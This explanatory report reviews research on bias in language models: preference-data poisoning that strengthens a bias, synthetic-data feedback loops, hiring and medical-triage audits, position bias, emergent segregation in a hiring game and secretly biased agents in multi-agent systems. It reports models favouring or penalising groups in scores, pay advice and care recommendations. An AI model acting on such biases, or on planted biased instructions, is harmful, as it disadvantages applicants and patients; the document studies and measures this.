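In one common form of preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is:

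new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((score of A − score of B) / β)

If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores an answer with "he" 0.1 higher than the same answer with "she", training multiplies the odds of "he" by exp(1), or 2.72, which turns a 70/30 split into 86/14. Repeating the training from the new model with the same score difference makes the split 95/5. If the reward model instead scored "she" 0.1 higher, each round would multiply the odds of "she" by 2.72.

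A reward model can acquire such a preference by accident, because a label records which answer a person preferred but not why. If the better-written answers in a dataset also describe men, the reward model may learn to reward describing men as well as good writing.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested in *Alignment Tampering* whether biased preference data alone can strengthen a bias in a clean model, meaning one whose biased answers are no better than its others. The bias was use of the word "AI", which is harmless. They built preference data in which answers containing the word were usually better, trained reward models on this data, and used the reward models to train two clean models. The share of answers with the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

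In a further test, Hahm and colleagues mixed a few biased pairs into ordinary preference data. The bias began to grow once biased pairs made up 5% of the data, a share small enough that a developer could miss the problem. The test used a reward model to pick the best of several answers and did not involve retraining the language model. It doesn't show how often real preference data link quality to gender or race in this way.

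### Training on a model's own text

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, could let a bias grow from one generation of models to the next. A similar feedback loop can occur when recruiters follow a model's advice and their decisions become training data.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then ran five rounds in which the model wrote new biographies and was trained on them. In one version, each new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human-written one, and the model wrote the rest, about half of the text. In the other, the model was given three human-written examples and wrote the whole biography.

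After each round, the researchers showed the model unseen biographies written by humans and asked it to choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as physician for a nurse. For each of the 28 professions, they calculated the difference between its accuracy for men and for women. They combined these differences by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. They also tracked the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they trained another copy repeatedly on the human-written biographies.

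The table gives the gender gap in percentage points, followed by the MMLU score. Round 1 is the initial training on human biographies.

| Round | Human text only | Half model-written | Wholly model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 2 | 12.6 / 40.3 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 |
| 3 | 11.3 / 38.2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 |
| 4 | 12.4 / 36.3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 |
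| 5 | 12.6 / 34.6 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 |
| 6 | not reported | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 |

Training on synthetic text increased the gap, while training on human text kept it between 11 and 13 points. The researchers also claim that bias grows before quality falls, but the evidence for this is mixed. With half-synthetic biographies, the gap first increased while the MMLU score was almost unchanged, but the largest increase, from 15.9 to 20.4, came after the score had dropped from 42.1 to 35.5. With fully synthetic biographies, the gap peaked in round 3 and then shrank as the model's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing.

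The fall in MMLU scores is also a poor sign of damage from synthetic text. In round 5, the model trained on half-synthetic biographies scored 33.8, compared with 34.6 for the copy trained only on human text. Most of that model's fall therefore seems to come from repeatedly training a small model on short biographies, and only the wholly synthetic version did much worse.

Proskurina and colleagues also cite perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which fell from 16.1 to 10.6 in the half-synthetic version. However, they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's own writing can be easier for it to predict even if the model hasn't improved.

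The claim has more support from another setup, in which each round restarted training from the same earlier model instead of continuing from the latest one. With half-synthetic text, the gap rose to 17.5 in the first synthetic round while the MMLU score stayed at 42.2. The gap then moved between 14.2 and 18.3 without a clear trend. With wholly synthetic text, the gap did build up, from 16.4 in the first synthetic round to a peak of 19.7 in the fourth, and ended at 18.9. The MMLU score was still 39.4 at that peak.

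The results for single professions were unstable, so the overall pattern deserves more weight than any single figure. Before the synthetic rounds, the model recognised male attorneys 20.5 points more often than female ones when the alternative was "paralegal". By the last round, this difference was 49 points in one arrangement, 50 in another, 12 in the third and almost zero in the fourth.

### Evidence against a steady build-up

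*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that traits did not build up over repeated training in most of its experiments. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or cynicism about human nature, and repeatedly trained new models on the previous generation's outputs. Another language model scored how strongly each generation showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the starting level in the fourth cycle or later.

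When each cycle restarted from the original model and trained it to imitate the latest outputs, traits mostly stayed level or faded. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents showed amplification. In chat experiments, the optimistic trait grew after the researchers introduced it with 24 examples, but faded almost completely when they used 26. None of ten repeats that changed only the random numbers in the later cycles reproduced the growth. Where traits did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and in one case it turned into rows of emojis.

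Preference training was the exception. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues used the newest model's answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected. Traits grew reliably when training continued from the latest model, and the text often remained fairly coherent, although sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. This fits the formula for preference training, in which each round multiplies the odds again only if it starts from the previous round's result.

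The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Proskurina and colleagues found the largest gap when each round of training continued from the latest model. When training restarted each time, they found little sign that the gap built up steadily with half-synthetic text, but it did grow over several rounds with wholly synthetic text. The two papers also measured different things. Roe and colleagues studied personas and beliefs, and a small but harmful change in how a model treats women could fall below their 15-point threshold.

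Real training data also contain more than the previous model's output. Proskurina and colleagues cite research showing that including enough human text can prevent or slow the loss of quality. Neither experiment tested whether it also limits bias.

### Model size and frontier models

Larger models are generally more capable, but their bias can also be more consistent. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested 16 open models, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. It used sentences that contained enough information to determine the correct label, such as "credible" or "not credible", and changed only the politician, country or company named. The average strength of the bias was 0.105 in larger models and 0.076 in smaller ones, a modest difference relative to the variation in the results.

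For each sentence, a name's score was calculated by subtracting the average result for all names and dividing by the spread between names. Each name's scores were then averaged over many sentences. A high average therefore shows that a model consistently favours or penalises the same names. A larger model could score higher even if changing the name had a smaller effect on its probabilities.

Elbouanani and colleagues also report weaker bias in models with instruction training than in base models (0.346 compared with 0.432), with the same names favoured in both. They give the same two figures for the variation between languages, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The direction of the bias is better supported, since it held across languages and prompts. However, the study covered politicians, countries and companies rather than job applicants, and did not include closed models such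 as GPT or Gemini.

How far these findings apply to frontier models, the most capable ones available, depends on the stage. Lowering the temperature strengthens whichever answer is already likelier in a model of any size. The argument about preference training applies nearly as widely, because its formula doesn't depend on size either, but whether the training strengthens or weakens a skew depends on what the raters and the reward model favour. Training on synthetic text widened the gender gap in a very small model, but whether the gap kept growing over later rounds depended on how much of the text the model wrote and on where each round of training started.

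For gender and occupation, pretraining appears to have lowered women's share in OLMo 7B, and post-training raised it in both generations of OLMo. The rise probably isn't unique to OLMo. Chen, Zhan and colleagues found a strong lean towards female characters in all ten models they tested, and Gadhia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Timoleon that found a similar lean in proprietary and open models. The size of the shift in a 7-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to its size in a frontier model, because the frontier model's developer may use different preference data and many more rounds of training. An employer also can't assume that a finished model will favour men because its training text leans male.

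## What audits of decisions about people find

In audit experiments, researchers give a finished model cases that are identical except for a cue to group membership, then compare the outputs to see which groups it favours. Published results differ on which groups models favour, partly because the experiments cover different occupations and present candidates in different ways.

### How an audit experiment works

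The method is older than language models. Labour economists send employers invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the replies, which they call a correspondence experiment. To test a language model for the payroll job, an auditor would:

1. take a real or invented application;
2. make two copies that differ only in the cue, such as the first name and pronouns;
3. send each copy to the model separately, with the employer's own instructions;
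4. repeat this with many applications and average the difference in scores or selection rates.

Both copies contain the same qualifications, so any average difference beyond chance comes from the cue. Pairing also usually takes fewer files, because differences in quality between applicants cancel out. If the auditor instead uses different files for women and men, and about 30% pass, estimating the gap to within 4.8 percentage points takes about 700 files per gender.

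In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district. They changed only the names and pronouns in the résumés and interview transcripts, as Knowledge at Wharton explains. Other researchers randomise the details of many invented résumés instead of comparing matched pairs, as in the test of five models that VoxDev's *AI in hiring* (2025) describes. With enough résumés, the other details balance out between the groups being compared.

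An audit experiment measures the effect of the cue, which is narrower than the effect of gender or race. A first name can also suggest age or social class, and the model may react to those. Making the copies otherwise identical removes any difference in how women and men describe themselves. If a model marks down a style of writing that is more common among women, it will score the two copies the same and still disadvantage real women.

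A finding of no bias is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows the test could have detected bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of commercial and open models, points out that researchers rarely check this and often test only one condition. One way to check is to tell the model to favour one group and see whether the measured gap changes.

Equal scores across groups don't show that the scores are accurate. A model that gives every applicant 70 out of 100 would pass a test for equal scores, but it wouldn't help an employer choose between applicants. Researchers also usually test a general model with their own prompt, while an employer may buy a product that has different instructions, a cut-off score and a recruiter who reviews the results.

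### The PNAS study of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Automating inequality?* (cited in Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026), an audit of both the writing and the screening of résumés. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan had planned the experiment two years earlier. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (2024) registered a design with three conditions: the prompt describes the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender.

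*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) lists the six models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers varied only the job seeker's gender, then had models score the candidates and suggest a salary.

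The first differences appeared in the writing, where résumés for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, then trained a classifier to guess the intended gender from the remaining words. It was right 81% of the time, so deleting the name from such a résumé does not reliably hide the applicant's gender from a model.

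Averaged over all occupations, the gender gap in screening scores was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated first screening for the occupations with under 10% women, a woman's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's.

The gap in scores had two sources. Models scored the same document differently when the researchers changed the stated gender from female to male, which is the effect an ordinary audit experiment measures. The wording that the models had chosen for women and men also affected the scores. A woman who lets a model write her résumé could therefore lose points for both its wording and her stated gender.

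In salary advice, the gaps did not cancel out. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large gender pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. When a first name was the only cue, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 suggested more.

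The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. Adding detailed information about education and experience made the résumés for women and men more alike, but the bias in scoring remained. Asking for gender neutrality changed almost nothing. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that an instruction to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%, over seven times the original gap in scores. Their scores rose in every kind of occupation, including those where women already had an advantage. This shows that the experiment could detect a preference when there was one.

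The study covers English-language résumés and the US labour market, and, as Bot Mutiny stresses, it did not follow real recruitment or measure lost wages. Models also generated the résumés, which gave them more freedom to invent gendered details than they would have when polishing a real applicant's draft. The registration lists gender differences in the résumés and in screening rates as the main outcomes. The analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell from the registration whether the researchers had planned to split the occupations at 10% and 80% women.

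An earlier test with a different design supports the occupational pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created over 14,000 CVs typical of the Mexican labour market, in six occupational categories, and switched only the name and the stated gender. Women's CVs for traditionally masculine jobs, such as truck driver, scored higher when switched to a man's name and gender, and men's CVs for jobs in nursing and primary teaching scored higher when switched to a woman's.

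### What a 4.8-point gap does to a shortlist

Whether 4.8 points is a large gap depends on what share of applicants pass. If 30% of men and 25.2% of women pass, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If 20% of men and 15.2% of women pass, the gap is the same, but the ratio is 0.76, which fails the rule.

The 4.8-point gap in pass rates would probably change, though, if an employer moved the cut-off. It is more realistic to assume that the difference in scores stays the same. If women's and men's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, a gap of 4.8 points when 30% of men pass means that women score 0.14 standard deviations lower on average. The last two columns apply that difference to stricter cut-offs.

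| Men who pass | Women who pass, gap fixed at 4.8 points | Ratio | Women who pass, score difference fixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.2% | 0.84 | 25.2% | 0.84 |
| 20% | 15.2% | 0.76 | 16.2% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 5.2% | 0.52 | 7.7% | 0.77 |

Under either assumption the ratio falls as the employer becomes more selective. The same model with the same bias could pass the four-fifths test at a firm that interviews three in ten applicants and fail it at a firm that interviews one in ten.

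Combining occupations can hide the gap altogether. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to be electricians, and 252 women and 300 men pass. Another 1,000 of each apply to be nurses, and 300 women and 252 men pass. In the pooled figures, 552 women and 552 men pass, a ratio of 1.00. For this reason, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted by SMC España, recommends auditing each occupation separately. Official guidance on New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to tell auditors to pool positions and employers, according to Fortune's (2026) coverage of a study of deployed tools.

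### Studies that find women favoured

Carrasco Farré also suggests that the offsetting gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. This could be true of studies that covered different occupations, but it doesn't explain why several experiments found an advantage for women across many occupations.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on choices between two candidates for the same job, one with a female name and one with a male name. The models chose the woman more often across a range of professions. A later report by Rozado for the Manhattan Institute notes that the scores were closer to parity when the models rated the résumés one at a time. A small preference that hardly shows in a rating can decide a choice between two equally good candidates, because little else separates them.

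Gaebler and colleagues also found moderate differences by race and gender in the teaching applications. The later version of their paper, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), reports that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates across several variations of the experiment. They suspect that post-training meant to correct bias caused this, but they did not establish the cause.

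In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. The models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates, with effects comparable to those of six months to a year of extra education. The effects were small in models that had only been pretrained. Post-training made the advantage about five times as large for women (a 396% increase) and Black candidates (413%), and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large.

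The disability result suggests that post-training doesn't simply favour every disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues also found that skills and work experience counted for more after post-training, and that the increase was greater for women and Black candidates. When a file lacked this information, marginalised groups lost more than other candidates, and disabled candidates lost the most. An audit's result may therefore depend on how much detail researchers put in the test résumés.

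Brookings, a US research institute, describes an earlier audit with the opposite result. The 2024 audit ran 27 tests on language models that match résumés to job descriptions and found discrimination by gender and race, particularly against Black men. Those models retrieve the documents most similar to a query and do not write a recommendation, so the result may be weak evidence about chat models. Still, it shows why auditors should test combinations of race and gender, such as Black men and White women.

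The order of the candidates can matter far more than their gender. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of three small models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of comparisons between a woman and a man. It chose the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8% of them. If the researchers used both orders equally often, these figures imply the following:

| Candidate | Chosen when in the preferred position | Chosen when in the other position |
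|---|---|---|
| Woman | 97.6% | 12.0% |
| Man | 88.0% | 2.4% |

The candidates' positions determined most choices, and gender mattered mainly in the few cases where the model chose the candidate outside its preferred position. In mixed-gender pairs, Claude 3 Haiku chose the candidate in its preferred position 84.3% of the time, and Llama 3 8B did so 72.3% of the time. Rozado's experiment with 22 models also found that most favoured the candidate listed first.

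If the employer's software lists candidates in random order, position bias does not disadvantage any group, although it makes individual decisions arbitrary. If the software lists them by application date or surname, and these differ between groups, position bias favors some groups over others. In an audit that always lists the woman first, a preference for the first candidate would look like a preference for women.

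### Bias that direct questions miss

All these experiments stated the group or signalled it with a name. A model may have learned in post-training to treat such cues carefully and still react to less obvious ones, such as dialect. In the best-known study of this, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, without mentioning race. According to the summary in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), several widely used models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs, convict them of a crime and sentence them to death. The same models described African Americans in positive terms when the question named the group.

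The newest of those models, GPT-4, is now old, but the 2026 comparison of tweets in the two dialects shows that the bias has not disappeared. For hiring, the risk is probably greater in chat interviews and speech transcripts than in résumés, which most people write in the standard dialect.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. Models that did well on tests of explicit bias still made stereotyped associations and decisions on tests of implicit bias. Psychologists define explicit bias as what people express when asked, and implicit bias as what shows in their associations and choices. An explicit test might ask a model whether women are worse at science than men, an idea current models readily reject. An implicit test might have the model match a woman's name and a man's name with words, or assign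 one person to a science workshop and the other to an arts workshop.

Both kinds of test can be accurate. A model asked about women and science can give an answer that was reinforced by thousands of training examples. In the workshop task, neither assignment is offensive on its own, and the stereotype appears only when someone counts the choices over many trials. But this forced choice may exaggerate the effect on real decisions, because the two people differ only in their names. A recruiter's files also contain qualifications, which can outweigh a weak association.

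Developers' own bias scores tend to be closer to explicit tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have published results for several models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that Parrish, Chen and colleagues released in 2022. Many BBQ questions describe two people from different groups and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that nobody can know. For these questions, the bias score is:

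(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers that pick a person − 1)

The BBQ bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no measured bias. Suppose a model correctly declines to choose in 980 of 1,000 questions and follows the stereotype in the other 20. Its accuracy is 0.98 and its bias score is 0.02 × (2 × 20/20 − 1) = 0.02, which is almost perfect, although the model followed the stereotype every time it made a choice. A screening tool has to rank or score every applicant, so it cannot avoid bias by declining to answer. A BBQ score near 0 is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat applicants alike.

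### An audit of emergency care

In medicine, a difference between groups is not always bias, because age and sex can change the likely diagnosis. An auditor therefore needs either decisions that group membership should not affect or a standard for how much it should affect them. *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* takes the first approach. It examines the choice of a nurse for home visits in China, in cases where demographic details are irrelevant to the nurse's qualifications and the patient's clinical needs.

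Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, took 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented, and wrote 32 versions of each. One version had no social details, and the other 31 each assigned the patient to a different group while keeping the clinical facts the same. Nine models answered questions about triage, tests and treatment, producing over 1.7 million outputs. The researchers compared these with each model's answers to the version without social details and with physicians' judgement.

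The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the physicians considered appropriate. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having a high income, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those described as having a low or middle income.

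Counting only how much care each group received would leave out the harm done by unnecessary care. An unnecessary invasive procedure exposes a patient to risk, and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can delay treatment of a physical illness. The experiment labelled the patient's group directly in the text, more prominently than many medical records would, so it may overstate how often the models would react to it in practice.

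### How severe the bias is

Marin-Llobet and colleagues take the gravest view of this evidence. They argue that language models amplify human bias, and that the models' bias is largely covert, grows with each generation, spreads to users, and "far exceeds tolerable levels". They also cite work in which models developed biases toward newly invented groups, which existing prejudice can't explain. One of the three, Lehr, owns shares in a company involved in removing bias from machine-learning models, though the company doesn't build language models and did not fund the work.

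The title of *Minimal But Conditional*, by contrast, describes the bias as small and dependent on conditions. The figures in the PNAS study fit that description better, at least for gender. The 2.7% gap in scores is modest, and Carrasco Farré notes that the 1.6% gap in suggested pay is far below the actual gender pay gap, but warns that small differences add up when a model applies them automatically. If 100,000 women applied for jobs in male-dominated occupations and the simulation's result carried over, 4,800 fewer of them would pass the first screen than if they had the same chances as men.

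Covert bias is the best-supported claim in Marin-Llobet and colleagues' argument. In both the dialect experiments and the work of Bai and colleagues, models gave unbiased answers to direct questions but biased answers to indirect ones. The 81% accuracy of the classifier in the PNAS study raises a practical concern, since a model could infer gender from a résumé that never states it.

Their claim about amplification is weaker for hiring. They cite five works to show that models exaggerate bias relative to their training data and to people. These concern dialect, judgements from faces, cognitive dissonance, moral decisions and a text-to-image generator, and none is an audit of hiring with résumés. Wang and colleagues did compare models with human employers, using the results of past correspondence experiments. The models' advantage for women was 190% larger than the employers'. But the models'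 penalty for disabled candidates was smaller, and the models favoured Black candidates, whereas the employers discriminated against them.

The claim that bias is growing also needs more evidence. Marin-Llobet and colleagues reason that post-training reduces overt bias but leaves covert bias to grow as models get larger. The tests of politicians, countries and companies by Elbouanani and colleagues partly fit this, because larger models had slightly stronger and more consistent preferences. Showing a trend in hiring would require running the same audit, with the same files and prompts, on successive versions of a model. Comparing the PNAS study with the work of Wang and colleagues can't show one, because they used different occupations and résumés.

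The results on race seem to conflict most. Models favoured Black candidates in Wang and colleagues' experiments but penalised speakers of African American English in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments. Both results could hold for the same model. Post-training may train a model to respond favourably when a file identifies an applicant as Black, without changing what it associates with the dialect. The same applicant could then benefit from the name on a résumé but be penalised in a transcribed interview. An employer that audits only the résumé stage would record an advantage for Black applicants and miss the later penalty.

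## Biases that arise while a model is in use

Most audits give a model each case separately and word the question the same way each time. They can miss biases that form as the model receives the results of its own decisions, and biases that depend on how the question is worded. Removing prejudice from the training text, the source of many other biases, would not be enough to prevent these. In one set of experiments, for example, models segregated groups that the researchers had made up.

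### A hiring game with invented groups

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, adapted a game that psychologists had already used with people. The player is a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has the same steps:

1. The player sees one vacancy and one applicant from each group, with no other information about the applicants.
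2. The player recommends one of the four.
3. The player learns at once whether the hire succeeded, which earns one point, or failed, which earns nothing.

Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this. The jobs fall into four types, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers rank high only on competence and childcare aides only on warmth.

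The researchers measured segregation with entropy, which is highest when a group's hires are spread evenly across the job types:

segregation score = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ p · log₂ p)

Here p is the share of a group's hires that went to each job type. A score of 0 means every group was spread evenly across the types, and 2 means each group was confined to a single type. A group with 70% of its hires in one type, 20% in a second and 10% in a third contributes 0.84, the average score of human players. The newest models from each developer averaged 1.39, equivalent to 85% of a group's hires in one type and 15% in another. Random assignment scores 0.25 rather than 0 because each group has only about ten hires, which rarely spread evenly by chance.

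OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 1.83. The lowest among the newest models was 0.89, for Qwen 2.5 72B when it reasoned before answering. In similar tasks, scores averaged 1.13 when models placed refugees in cities and 1.26 when they placed conscripts in military camps.

The invented names do not explain most of this, because a group that mostly became doctors in one game could become janitors in the next. On a measure of how much the assignments varied between games, models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when it answered without reasoning, so it may have associated some names with certain jobs from the start. In games with real racial groups and jobs stereotypically linked to them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still segregated strongly, but in much the same way each time, which suggests that they were following stereotypes from training.

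### How one failure becomes a stereotype

In an example reported by Tech Brew, a model received feedback that someone it had hired as a doctor had failed. It then avoided hiring other members of that person's group as doctors and gave them jobs as janitors instead.

Suppose the first doctor's job goes to an Aima, who fails, and the second goes to a Tufa, who succeeds. A player who follows the best record will then keep hiring Tufas as doctors. Even when a Tufa eventually fails, the group's record may be 9 out of 10. The Aima record stays at 0 out of 1 because the player never hires another Aima doctor, though three more attempts would probably have raised it to 3 out of 4. Meanwhile, the Aimas hired as janitors succeed 90% of the time, which seems to confirm that the job suits them.

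Segregation can arise even when the first doctor succeeds, as happens in nine games out of ten, because a player who repeats successful choices has no reason to try the other three groups. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had earlier shown in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* how this lack of exploration can give people false stereotypes. A discriminative model could develop the same problem if an employer kept retraining it only on the people it had selected.

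In this game, any way of filling the jobs produces an average of 36 successes in 40 rounds, so a model that segregates does as well on average as one that doesn't. Segregation harms the groups that the model shuts out of the better jobs.

Wu, Liu and colleagues also tested a version in which exploration could improve results. Each group had a 90% chance of success in one job type and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no difference. The researchers blame a lack of exploration, but the test was close to impossible even for a player who tried all groups equally. Even in 80 rounds, that player would see each group only five times per job type, far too few to tell 90% from 75%.

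### Why stronger models segregated more, and what helped

Within each model family, newer and larger models segregated more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku, whose score was close to that of random assignment. The researchers explain that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from past results, while weaker ones choose more randomly. The older model may therefore have treated groups evenly because it learned little during the game. Models with better scores on BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test, also tended to segregate more. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

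Letting models reason first helped only slightly, and raising the temperature to 1.5 made no clear difference for three of the four models tested. Asking them to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, had mixed results. A bonus for variety worked best. For each hire, the researchers added:

bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from the same group in the same job type)

The bonuses add up to 2.9 points if all ten jobs of one type go to a single group, and 6.7 if the jobs are spread as evenly as possible. Over the whole game, an even spread is worth about 15 extra points, on top of the 36 or so from successful hires. With this incentive, almost every model except Gemini scored below the level of random assignment. But the bonus rewards an even spread whether or not the groups are equally suited to the jobs. When the researchers made each group suited to a different job type, the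 bonus lowered the success rate.

Relevant information about the applicants also reduced segregation. In the refugee task, adding each person's age and education reduced the average segregation score by 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. A résumé contains much more relevant information than this, so segregation in real hiring may be weaker than in the game.

Real employers also wait months to find out whether a hire has worked out, and a tool that scores each résumé in a fresh prompt has no record of the results of earlier decisions. The risk is greater with an agent (a program in which a language model carries out a series of steps) that keeps notes on past hires. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 1.11 and 1.42 when the researchers ran them in a simple agent framework.

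### When several agents share a decision

An employer may divide the work among several agents, so that one summarises the applications, another scores them and a third settles doubtful cases. This can strengthen or weaken a bias, depending on whether the later agents share it.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this by planting a bias. Their agents predicted which students would fail a mathematics course. The researchers secretly instructed some of the agents to favour female students in borderline cases, then measured how far the predictions moved:

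shift = (fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate) + (rise in the other group's)

If the instruction lowers the predicted failure rate for women from 30% to 20% and raises it for men from 30% to 35%, the shift is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the simplest, one agent predicted whether students would fail. In the second, an explainer agent first described the patterns in the data to this predictor. The third added a judge agent and a discriminative model (gradient-boosted trees trained on past students). If the predictor and the trees agreed, the system used the trees' probability; otherwise, the judge decided.

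| Model | Predictor alone, biased | With an unbiased explainer | With an explainer, trees and a judge, only the predictor biased | Same arrangement, all three agents biased | Sum of the shifts from biasing each agent separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.090 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.476 | 0.077 | 0.366 | 0.188 |
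| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.296 | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.143 | 0.194 |

Adding an unbiased explainer weakened the bias in three models and strengthened it in two. Adding the trees and an unbiased judge then cut the shift by an average of 74%. The trees take no instructions, so the biased instruction could not affect them. This protection weakened when all three agents had the biased instruction, because the predictor disagreed with the trees more often and a biased judge settled the disagreements.

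The paper's abstract states that the combined bias can exceed the sum of the separate biases. With all three agents biased, this happened only in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, and the excess for GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error. In the other three models, the combined shift was smaller than the sum but larger than when only the predictor was biased. The test set was small, at about 79 students.

A planted instruction is more like sabotage than a learned bias, but other experiments have found that bias can grow without one. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), researchers passed judgements along chains of agents with roles such as doctor, lawyer and merchant. The last agent's output was more biased than the first's in every model they tested. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports that agents with no preset biases developed stereotypes about one another, which strengthened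 with more rounds of interaction and more decision-making power.

A biased minority can also sway other agents. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral agents running on Llama 3.2 moved towards the opinions of agents whose opinions were fixed. The neutral agents moved faster and further than a standard mathematical model of opinion change predicts, and their written reasons became more alike. Agreement among several agents may therefore provide less independent confirmation than a recruiter would expect.

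### A preference for text written by models

Applicants can also be at a disadvantage because they wrote their own applications instead of using a language model. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of texts about the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the models had to choose which to buy, recommend or include in a literature review. They saw each pair in both orders.

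A preference for the model's text may reflect its quality rather than bias, so the researchers asked people to choose between the same texts without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often each chose the model-written version.

| Item | Written by GPT-4: chosen by models | Chosen by people | Written by GPT-3.5: chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
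| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

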